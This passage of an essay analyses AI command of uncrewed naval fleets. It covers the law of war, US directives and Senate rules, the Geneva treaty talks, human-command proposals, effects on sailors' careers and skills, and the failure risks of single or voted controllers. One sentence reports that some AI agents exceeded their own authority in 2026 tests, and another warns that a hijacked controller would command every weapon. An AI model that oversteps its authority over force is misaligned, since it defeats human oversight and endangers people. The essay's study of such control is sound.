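One solution is to read "crew" as the people who operate the vessel, wherever they sit. Lawyers have already done this for aircraft. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by experts convened by Harvard, counts an aircraft as military if a disciplined crew controls, mans or preprogrammes it. Another solution is to treat a small boat as a weapon or as part of the ship that launched it, since a torpedo doesn't need a crew. That suits an explosive boat better than a 145-ton vessel that can stay at sea for months. Someone who takes "manned" literally would reject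 both and say that states need to change the definition.

The remote reading deals fairly well with the crew condition, but the requirement for a commissioned officer is a bigger obstacle to an AI commander because it concerns who is in command, not who is aboard. Article 29 doesn't seem to forbid a navy from listing one officer as the commander of all forty vessels. But if she doesn't set the AI's limits and can't stop it, she commands in name only. The governments of 1907 were trying to prevent much the same situation, in which a ship fights under a flag with no commissioned officer really in charge. No court seems to have decided whether such a listing would be enough.

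### American policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition. The directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Defences against missiles and other fast attacks are exempt from the senior review if a person supervises them, and since 2023 the exemption has included defences for uncrewed vessels.

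The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined "appropriate". A flexible word makes some sense, because a weapon that shoots at missiles needs less supervision than one that shoots at boats. But it also lets a navy argue that an admiral exercised all the required judgement when she switched on the AI.

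The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If the link to an uncrewed vehicle fails, its semi-autonomous weapons must not select new targets. In the strait, a fleet that only nominates targets would therefore have to hold fire on the unidentified boat once the jamming began, while a fleet that senior officials had approved as fully autonomous could keep selecting targets.

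In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it, and NDTV republished the report. A chapter on the future describes systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, whereas a human starts them now. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine doesn't provide them.

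The doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. If an AI starts the attack, a commander will answer for timing she didn't choose. That is fair when she is watching and can stop the attack, but much less fair when jamming has cut her off. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be true now even if the new chapter describes where the department is heading.

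President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. His memorandum of 5 June calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This phrase doesn't settle whether an AI commander is acceptable, because one could respect the chain of command by obeying the admiral above it. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had 90 days to make the update, which ran out on about 3 September.

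No new weapons directive seems to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the milestones in a memo of 30 November, including the choice of a commander by 7 January. They don't include a new weapons directive, though the memo is only about setting up the command. The 2023 directive still applies unless the Pentagon has privately replaced it.

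The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define human responsibility in law. In June, as part of the yearly defence bill, it approved rules that would require systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The military would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The rules would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but the committee otherwise largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to use them as much as possible.

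The records and the reports of failures would make command responsibility much easier to apply, because an admiral could no longer say she had no way to know about earlier mistakes. The plan is weaker on testing, because the committee would assign it to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

None of this is law yet. A vote to open debate on the bill failed in the Senate in July, and the Senate had still not taken it up by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the House and Senate committees were negotiating a compromise between it and the bill the House had passed. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The rules might well return, because Jack Reed, who helped write the bill they largely follow, is in line to chair the Senate committee after the Democrats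 won the midterm elections.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair put successive drafts to the group, and by September 2026 more than 70 states considered the work a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

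The final report the group adopted that month is weaker than some members wanted. Human Rights Watch complains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report doesn't reflect all the progress the group had made, but still calls it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

A five-day conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night. At around two in the morning on 21 November, it still committed states to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia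 objected, and by half past three the wording was that states would "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions. Løvold's publisher campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

States now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

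The ICRC's first prohibition could rule out an AI commander, since the main reason to appoint one is that it can respond to situations nobody foresaw. Much would depend on how a treaty defined "unpredictable". The second might not apply in the strait, because a fleet that fires at a boat is arguably targeting the boat, even though it kills the people aboard. The countries most likely to build such a fleet have the least interest in signing a treaty. For the next few years at least, an AI fleet will have to comply only with the existing law of war and its owner's rules.

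### Answering for a shot without approving it

Two recent proposals would keep a person responsible for an autonomous force without requiring her to approve each attack. Hepworth and colleagues call theirs "meaningful human command", in response to "meaningful human control", a phrase popular among people who want to regulate autonomous weapons. They think the idea of meaningful human control is based on a fairly simple machine and an operator who manages its every move, and that it makes less sense as people go from controlling robots to commanding them.

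One proposal builds on mission command and cites Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to decide and to lead. In a strait, for example, an admiral might tell the fleet to protect tankers, risk up to three of its own vessels, hold fire unless someone shoots first, and withdraw after six hours without contact. If the fleet then kills someone while acting within those limits, she is accountable for having set them.

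This is a sensible way to divide the work, and close to what a good admiral would do with human captains. But a human captain answers for ignoring her instructions, and fear of a court martial is one reason admirals can trust captains they can't see. With an AI, all the responsibility falls on the admiral. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. The proposal also needs software that reliably follows a short statement of intent, and Lamparth and colleagues' war game gives some reason to doubt that language models would.

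Annett and Giordano's proposal, "synthesized command", has changed a good deal in less than a year. In September 2025 they wanted immediate human approval whenever a system designated or attacked a target. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field would be able to override the system. An archive would record what each of them did so investigators could trace responsibility.

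*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, argues that final approval is the wrong safeguard. It says the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets by the time it asks a person to approve a strike, which leaves that person few real choices. This is right, because an officer who must say yes or no to sinking a boat can't go back ten minutes and send a vessel to look at it.

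Their alternative is to build the commander's intent into the software. They describe an AI's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), in which low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the aim of the mission, and high frequencies for quick reactions. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the situation. What the fleet actually does is in effect the product:

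*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

Suppose the AI scores ramming a suspicious boat at 10, multiplies that score by a weight the commander sets, and rams only if the result is above 5. Near a fishing fleet the commander sets the weight at 0.3, so the result is 3 and the AI doesn't ram. If the boat speeds up and the score rises to 20, the result is 6 and the AI rams. Weights suit matters of degree, such as how close to approach. An absolute rule, such as never firing on people in the water, needs a weight of zero or a separate lock, because otherwise a high enough score will override it. Annett and Giordano allow for constraints as well as weights, but they report no trial of their scheme on a real force.

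In their scheme, responsibility extends to the design of the software as well as the decisions people make with it. This solves part of Sparrow's problem, because someone has to choose and test the weights. It could also repeat the confusion of Kunduz, with designers, testers and officers each responsible for a small part. A navy could avoid this by having one admiral sign for the whole configuration, for a particular stretch of water and a fixed period, much as a captain activates the firing rules in Aegis. She would need to see how the weights had performed in trials, because the numbers alone would mean little to her. She would also need the right to refuse to send the fleet out with them, or she would become the crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she couldn't control.

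## What happens to the sailors and officers

The admiral who signs for an AI's settings would keep her job, but many of the people who serve under her today might not. Critics of autonomous fleets often treat four objections as one: sailors and officers lose their posts and careers, the navy loses skills it will need when the software fails, the military profession loses its purpose, and the people who remain may have to take orders from a machine. These objections need separate answers, because a navy can compensate a sailor for losing her post, but money can't restore a skill that nobody has practised for twenty years.

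### Gaps at sea

Supporters answer the objection about jobs by saying that uncrewed vessels fill gaps and displace nobody. The US Navy does have a shortage of sailors at sea. Congress authorised 344,600 active-duty sailors for the 2026 fiscal year, but the Navy had 20,683 vacant sea-duty positions on 3 December 2025, with 88.2% filled, according to Navy Matters' *Billet Gaps* (2026), a post on a blog that is scathing about the Navy's leaders. In 2022 the blog put the number of vacancies at 5,000 to 6,000.

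The Navy is short of ships too. Acting Navy Secretary Cao told senators on 17 November 2026 that it had 286 and needed 355. He blamed the shortage for deployments that now last close to a year instead of the intended seven months (Nieberg and Roza, 2026, *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are ‘because’ there aren’t enough ships*). If an uncrewed vessel took over a patrol, a tired crew could go home sooner and nobody would lose a job.

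The shortage of people may not last, though. The table combines figures from two articles by Ceder (2026), *Navy hits 45,000 recruits three months ahead of schedule* and *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*.

| Fiscal year | Recruiting goal | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37,700 | about 30,200 |
| 2024 | 40,600 | 40,978 |
| 2025 | 40,600 | 44,096 |
| 2026 | 45,000 | 45,112 |

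Suppose the Navy paid for forty medium uncrewed vessels by retiring four destroyers, which cost about as much to run. That would eliminate 1,360 posts, or less than 7% of the gap at sea. The Navy could move those sailors to other ships if their trades matched the empty posts. Or it could recruit 1,360 fewer people, about 3% of a year's intake, and dismiss nobody. The supporters' reply is a good one at this scale.

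The Navy's empty posts could not absorb the cuts from a much larger shift to uncrewed vessels. *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says* (Seck, 2026) reports that Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, told a commission on the Navy's future in September that he had seen reports of a 96% to 4% split between crewed and uncrewed systems. "We need to start killing manned programs," he said. Judging by the figures for empty posts, the Navy has about 175,000 posts at sea. If uncrewed vessels replaced half of the crewed fleet, about 88,000 of those posts would disappear, more than four times the number now empty.

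Shortal was giving a personal view, and the Navy's leaders want more people. Adm. Caudle said in August that the service had to add personnel to be ready for several conflicts at once, according to Military Times' *After Epic Fury, Navy may need an extra $8 billion to be solvent, CNO says* (2026). Vice Adm. Jeffrey Czerewko, who heads Navy personnel, said in January that his goal was to "ruthlessly pursue strength, growth", according to DVIDS's *CNP Leads Discussion on “Right Sailor, Right Place, Right Time” at SNA symposium* (2026).

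### New jobs for old

Uncrewed vessels also create work for sailors. In 2024 the Navy set up the robotics warfare specialist rating, a trade for enlisted sailors who operate and maintain robotic systems. On 24 September 2026 it formed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia to test systems in realistic conditions and write tactics for them, according to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). The centre won't command the uncrewed units already in the fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*.

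The centre's first job is to teach sailors to use the systems in combat. In *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, Ceder (2026) quotes Caudle as saying that "a prototype is not combat power" until a trained sailor can use it. The centre will also help write guidelines on the limits commanders should set for systems that may lose contact with people. Orders like these would have decided what the fleet in the strait did once the jamming began.

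There will be fewer of these jobs than old ones. The four destroyers had 1,360 people aboard. On the earlier estimates, forty vessels need four to fourteen operators at a time, or 20 to 70 people over five shifts, plus perhaps several hundred mechanics ashore.

Lt. Gen. Eubank says that AI agents will strengthen Army Cyber Command's workforce, not replace it, and that people will still be essential to manage, check and retrain the agents. MeriTalk also reports that his command has mapped out a team of agents for protecting networks. His promise that agents won't replace people is credible while the agents need close supervision, but the command hopes to reduce that supervision. If people check the agents' work less often, the command will need fewer people, unless it takes on more work.

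Most of the posts at risk in a navy would disappear because the ships have no crew aboard, not because software commands them. In the earlier comparison, taking the crew off one destroyer removed 340 posts, and giving an AI command of the ten vessels that replaced it removed at most 50 more. But the reply about gaps is weaker for the officer in charge of those 50. Officers compete for command, and selection boards turn many of them down, so giving command to an AI would remove a post that people want.

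### What the state owes them

A navy exists to defend a country, not to employ people. If it keeps a post it doesn't need, it spends money that could have protected someone. If the post is on a warship, it also endangers a sailor needlessly, which violates Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk. The state should therefore compensate people who lose their posts, but those losses are not a reason to reject a better fleet.

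The state still owes these people a good deal. A sonar operator with 15 years of service has spent that time learning a trade with few civilian employers, and American service members normally need 20 years to earn a pension. In 2011 the US Navy dismissed almost 3,000 mid-career sailors, mostly because their trades were overstaffed. It let those with at least 15 years retire early, but the others left before they had earned a pension.

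A navy that is removing crews from its ships knows about the change in advance, so it has less excuse for treating people this way. It can retrain sailors before their ships retire, recruit fewer replacements, and offer early pensions to those close to 20 years of service. The navy can afford this if the savings are real. Giving everyone who leaves two years' pay would use up two years of the savings on pay, and the navy would keep the savings after that.

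### How officers learn to command

An American admiral who commands a carrier group has usually spent about 25 years working up to the job. She starts by leading a division of perhaps twenty sailors and standing watch on the bridge, where she is responsible for the ship's safety for a few hours at a time. Then she runs a department, serves as second in command and, after some 15 to 20 years, takes command of a destroyer. Some officers first command a smaller ship, such as a minesweeper or patrol boat.

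In these jobs she can make mistakes while the stakes are fairly low and a superior can correct her. The navy also learns who is good at command. Suppose a hundred officers take small commands, twenty do well enough to get a destroyer, and four of those later lead a fleet. If software takes over the hundred small commands, the navy still needs four people to write the AI's intent and to take over when it fails. It would have to choose them without having seen them command anything.

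Taking the crews off ships need not cause this problem. Uncrewed vessels may well replace minesweepers and patrol boats first, but a lieutenant could command ten uncrewed boats from shore and learn a lot from it. She would learn less about leading frightened people, though she would get plenty of practice at deciding what to do about suspicious boats. An AI commander would take those decisions as well. **The navy would also notice the damage very late, because an officer who joins in 2027 wouldn't be due to lead a fleet until about 2052.**

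Supporters can point to simulators, in which an officer could fight more battles in a month than most admirals see in a career. That would probably make her a better tactician, but it wouldn't show how she decides when she is exhausted and knows that people will die if she is wrong.

### How fast skills fade

Researchers have measured some of the effects of automation on the skilled people who work with it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for navies, because command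 consists almost entirely of such mental work.

A study of Polish doctors is closer to the problem of the fast boat, because their job was to spot something suspicious. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth within months. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the patients may have differed, so the AI may not have caused the drop.

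Navies can sometimes recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, after officers began to worry about attacks on satellite navigation. The method still worked, and the textbooks still existed. Judging when to hold fire on a boat full of people would be a harder skill to recover, because officers can't learn it from a textbook.

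The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of such abilities "moral deskilling". In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she warns that automated weapons could cause it throughout the military profession, even with a human on the loop. This is plausible if people learn moral judgement partly by using it, because an officer who watches an AI and has to stop it only twice a year gets little practice. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute extends the worry to software that estimates a target's value and the likely casualties. If so, the loss could begin when software nominates targets, well before anyone appoints an AI commander.

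In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, a later paper, Vallor (2014) allows that technology could also restore or improve people's moral skills, though she thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. A navy could try to bring it about by having officers judge one in ten of the boats the fleet meets before seeing the software's answer. If the fleet meets 200 boats a day, that makes 7,300 decisions a year, or about three a week for each of fifty officers. If the fleet fired at those boats only when the officer and the software agreed, the practice wouldn't put fishermen at extra risk.

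This arrangement would also let the navy regularly measure whether its officers were getting worse. But an officer would have to agree to some attacks beforehand, so the AI would not have full command. The arrangement would also stop whenever an enemy jammed the link.

### What the profession is for

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington identified the officer's special skill as "the management of violence". On this view, an officer can practise her profession without being in danger, or even aboard, as long as she directs the force. An admiral who commands crewless ships is still doing an officer's work, but if an AI directs them while she watches, she is closer to the redundant captain in "The Ultimate Computer".

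Others think risk is essential to the profession. In February 2013 the Pentagon created a medal that drone operators could earn for their effect on a battle, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans and members of Congress objected that it would outrank awards for courage under fire, and the Pentagon cancelled it within about two months. People who feel this way should be more troubled by taking crews off ships than by how the ships are commanded afterwards. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, argues that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier", and questions whether deskilling is a suitable idea for analysing autonomous weapons.

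Sailors and officers have no right to insist that their work stay necessary. Steam engines made sail handling largely useless to navies, and nobody now thinks navies should have kept sails for the sailors' sake. But a loss of purpose could still put off recruits. Caudle said in October that Americans join the Navy because they want to be part of "a warrior culture". If he is right, a navy of people who watch screens may attract fewer recruits of that kind. It may also attract people who would never accept a year at sea, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

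Some officers might be glad to lose this part of the job. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing or witnessing something that violates one's conscience. *A Taste of Armageddon*, also in the Journal of Military Ethics, asks whether armed forces must replace soldiers with machines if that would reduce such injuries. Sparing people from killing is a benefit, but an admiral who learns that the limits she set led to the deaths of a family may suffer as much as a gunner who fired by mistake.

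### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre popularised the idea of the centaur, a team in which people direct machines and combine human judgement with mechanical speed. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict the reverse. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and they use the name for a team in which machines decide and people do the physical work. (Sparrow is the philosopher who argued that nobody could fairly answer for a killer robot's crimes.) Their argument goes like this:

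1. Software is improving at the mental work of war faster than robots are improving at the physical work.
2. Armed forces will therefore find it easier to replace the people who choose targets than the people who load and repair weapons.
3. Teams under machine direction will react faster, kill fewer of their own side by mistake, and beat teams under human direction.
4. Commanders have a duty to protect their troops and, in a just war, to win. They therefore have moral reasons to put machines in charge.

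The first two steps fit what Sparrow and Henschke describe in civilian life. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it, because robots are still bad at picking up varied objects. Sparrow and Henschke expect people at sea to keep servicing engines and loading weapons while software chooses routes, controls air defences and ranks targets. Uncrewed vessels are hard to repair at sea, which supports their prediction.

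The third step is a prediction that nobody has tested in war. In the Air Force's planning experiments, software was much faster than people, but people were still supposed to choose among its plans. Sparrow and Henschke also expect soldiers to obey such software even if it officially only advises them, because people rarely overrule a machine that is usually right. The evidence on this is mixed. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, and the Israeli personnel, if anything, distrusted the AI. But neither group had worked for months with a system that was nearly always right.

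Sparrow and Henschke consider several objections to machines commanding people. One is that an AI might use soldiers as cannon fodder. They reply that if the worry is wasted lives, it is a doubt about the AI's competence, which a good record would eventually remove. A deeper worry comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. It is hard to see how a machine could show respect for anyone's free will. Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, would add that a machine's power is always arbitrary because it can't take part in giving and asking for reasons.

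They reply to both that human commanders also send people to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers accepted this when they enlisted. They still sense that something is wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths, because it suggests machines matter more. They leave the conflict unresolved, but doubt that those responsible for winning wars should resist the change.

The point about consent is weaker than it looks. American recruits swear to obey the president and "the officers appointed over me". Software is not an officer, so today's sailors haven't agreed to take orders from an AI, though future recruits could. A human captain also differs from software in ways that matter to a sailor, who can ask him for reasons, complain about him to an admiral, and see him lose his command if he throws lives away.

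An uncrewed fleet can still put people in danger, even though the AI gives its orders to empty vessels. If one of the forty vessels in the strait loses its engine, for example, the AI may decide that four mechanics should go out and repair it under fire. The navy can let the AI request the mechanics but leave the order to an officer. If the trip takes three hours, giving the officer five minutes to think would delay the repair very little.

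Crewed ships nearby are a harder case. During a missile attack, the AI might direct a destroyer to move between the missiles and a carrier. There would be no time to consult anyone ashore, but the captain aboard the destroyer could decide within seconds whether to comply. A navy that gives an AI command of its uncrewed vessels should let her keep that choice, which also preserves some of the political check that comes from people being able to refuse orders.

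## Whether one controller should hold lethal force

A captain who may refuse an AI's order is a second authority, at least over her own ship. An uncrewed fleet under a single controller has nobody in that position. Supporters think single control would make the fleet quicker and better coordinated. Opponents think any failure in the controller would affect every vessel at once.

### What "single" can mean

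A "single AI" can mean one running program, many copies of one model, or one authority at the top of the fleet, and each arrangement has different weaknesses.

If one program on a control ship sends orders to forty vessels, the enemy can stop the orders by sinking that ship or jamming its radio. A navy can avoid this by putting a copy of the software on every vessel, so that sinking one leaves 39 controllers. But the copies share every error in the software. If the software mistakes a boat hauling in nets for one laying mines, it will do so on all forty vessels. Copies that see the boat from different angles may disagree about a borderline case, but they can't correct one another about something they have all learned wrongly.

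Armed forces already buy uncrewed systems in large enough numbers to make a shared software flaw a serious concern. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from one Californian firm, Neros Technologies, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). If they all run the same guidance software, a flaw in it could affect them all.

An authority is whoever makes the final decision, regardless of the computers involved. A human admiral is a single authority even if her vessels run software from ten companies. Forty copies of one model that each decide only for their own vessel have no common authority, though they will tend to make similar decisions.

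### The case for one controller

Unity of command, the principle that every unit working towards an aim should answer to one commander, is standard American doctrine. The Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944 illustrates why. Two American fleets, under William Halsey and Thomas Kinkaid, were covering the landings in the Philippines, but they had no common superior below Washington. Halsey took his ships north after a Japanese decoy force. Kinkaid had picked up a message that he took to mean some of Halsey's battleships were staying behind to guard the San Bernardino Strait. Nobody was guarding it, and a powerful Japanese force came through it and sank four American ships.

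A single controller would have known where its own battleships were. It would also have one picture of the battle. If six vessels each report a fast boat, separate controllers may think there are six boats, while a controller that receives all the reports can work out that there is only one. A single controller also wouldn't tell one vessel to block a channel it had told another to keep clear.

Simonetti and Tripodi describe how the German army of the 1920s brought different weapons together under one commander, and how radio then let commanders share information across a wide battlefield. They worry that a commander who can see everything and reach every unit may stop coaching subordinates and start moving them about like chess pieces, which wastes their initiative and damages their trust. This is less of a concern for an uncrewed fleet, because there are no crews whose trust could be damaged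 and software can attend to forty vessels at once. But a fleet built to rely on central orders may be unable to act when those orders stop.

### How a fleet divides up its work

A centralised fleet works roughly like this:

1. Every vessel reports its position, fuel, weapons and what its sensors detect.
2. The controller combines the reports into one picture and lists the tasks, such as identifying a boat or escorting a tanker.
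3. It estimates how well each vessel could do each task, for example how many minutes it would take to get there.
4. It compares the possible combinations and picks the best one overall.
5. It sends out the orders, and starts again when something changes.

A distributed fleet has no central planner. One common method resembles an auction:

1. Each vessel works out how soon it could do each task and bids for the one it can do soonest.
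2. It sends its bid to the vessels within range, and they pass on the best bids they have heard.
3. A vessel that hears of a better bid than its own gives up that task and bids for another.
4. The vessels set off once they agree on who has won what.

Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published a well-known version in 2009 and proved that, under certain conditions, it achieves at least half of the best possible score. An example shows how an auction can fall short. Two vessels have to meet two boats:

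| | Time to reach boat 1 | Time to reach boat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Vessel B | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

A central controller sends A to boat 2 and B to boat 1, and both arrive within four minutes. In a simple auction, A wins boat 1 with the best bid, two minutes, and B has to take boat 2, which it reaches after ten minutes.

Jamming turns central control into a disadvantage, because vessels that lose their controller finish their last order and then follow a standing rule, such as waiting or going home. If boat 1 turns towards a different tanker, nobody sends vessel B after it. If the enemy sinks the control ship, the fleet remains without a controller unless another vessel carries a backup and the rest accept it as their new controller. Navies with centralised fleets need to decide before they sail who commands the uncrewed systems "when the mothership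 goes down", in the words of a recent Shephard Media headline.

A fleet can lose contact with its operators without being attacked. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed American vessels drifting off California for almost an hour. This was one of several Navy tests in which operators lost contact with their boats because of Starlink-related problems, according to a Reuters report on Marine Link (2026). The Pentagon's orchestrator could have the same weakness. A senior official on the programme says in Newsroom America that it "places the operator at the center", which is good for human command but makes the link to the operator very important.

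Vessels that assign tasks by auction can carry on as long as they receive their neighbours' signals. If one sinks, the others detect that its signal has stopped and bid for its tasks. But if jamming splits the fleet in two, both halves may send a vessel to the same boat, or each may assume that the other is dealing with it, as Kinkaid did at Leyte. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that a true swarm has no single point of failure, but that such cooperation is largely unproven in combat. Drones in light shows mostly follow fixed routes under central control.

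Neither design settles who decides on force. A fleet can auction its errands and still leave the weapons to one officer.

### One fault, one trick, one intruder

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. They belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks that had little in common except CrowdStrike's software.

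Suppose a flaw makes the fleet's single controller attack one type of harmless boat, which accounts for 1 in 50 of the harmless boats the fleet meets. If the fleet meets 200 harmless boats a day, it attacks four on the first day. If the navy had bought eight different programs and put each on five vessels, the same flaw in one program would cause one attack every two days.

With eight programs, however, there are more chances of a flaw. If each program has an unrelated 10% chance of being flawed, the fleet with one program has a 10% chance of having a flaw and the fleet with eight has a 57% chance of having at least one. Both fleets average 0.4 wrongful attacks a day. **Putting different programs on different vessels makes it much less likely that the whole fleet goes wrong at once, though it doesn't reduce the average number of wrongful attacks.** It also leaves some vessels working properly,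 and their reports can reveal the fault.

If the AI mistakes a boat full of explosives for a trawler when the boat is steered in a certain way, an enemy that discovers this can send a dozen such boats past a dozen vessels on the same night. Human captains can be tricked too, but some are more suspicious than others, so the same trick is less likely to fool all of them.

An intruder who takes over the single controller gains control of every weapon in the fleet. The controller would also have every weapon available if it exceeded its own authority, as some AI agents did during tests in 2026. In a crewed fleet, a traitor would have to win over forty captains, or an admiral whose captains all obey her without question.

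Distributed fleets are vulnerable in a different way, because a hijacked vessel can send false messages to the others. In an auction, it could report that it is the closest to every boat and then do nothing. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many such members a group can tolerate. They imagined Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. If the traitors can forge what others have said, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group are traitors. A fleet of forty could therefore tolerate 13 hijacked vessels. But that helps only if an intruder has to break into the vessels one at a time. If they all have the same security hole, she can probably take over the whole fleet.

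### Three controllers and a vote

Engineers often protect a system against a faulty computer by having several computers vote. The space shuttle flew with four that ran identical software and compared their results. NASA knew that an error in that software would affect all four, so a fifth computer carried a separately written backup program.

Suppose that three controllers assess every boat and the fleet follows the majority. Each makes the wrong decision with probability *p*. The majority is wrong if exactly two controllers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

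chance of a wrong majority = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so voting cuts errors by a factor of more than 30. But the formula assumes that the controllers' errors are unrelated. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, and three controllers are no better than one. The table shows the cases in between, where all three controllers share some errors and the rest are unrelated. The last column assumes 200 harmless boats a day.

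| Share of errors common to all three | Wrong majority | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | one every 17 days |
| 10% | 0.12% | one every 4 days |
| 50% | 0.51% | about one a day |
| All | 1% | two a day |

Even a small overlap in errors removes much of the benefit. If all three share only a tenth of their errors, the fleet makes about four times as many wrongful attacks as it would if the errors were unrelated.

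### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

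Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Many of the shared mistakes involved geometry. For instance, more than one student, when writing a check for whether three points lie on a straight line, missed one of the ways they can do so. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain the overlap. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

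Advocates of running several programs criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same job to AI coding systems. The 48 programs that passed the first tests came from five coding tools and many models. Two or more programs failed the same test 429 times in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated. Geometry was again the main problem. Many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, and the two can differ.

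Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. So voting protects very well against one unusually bad program, but not against a mistake that most of the programs in the group make.

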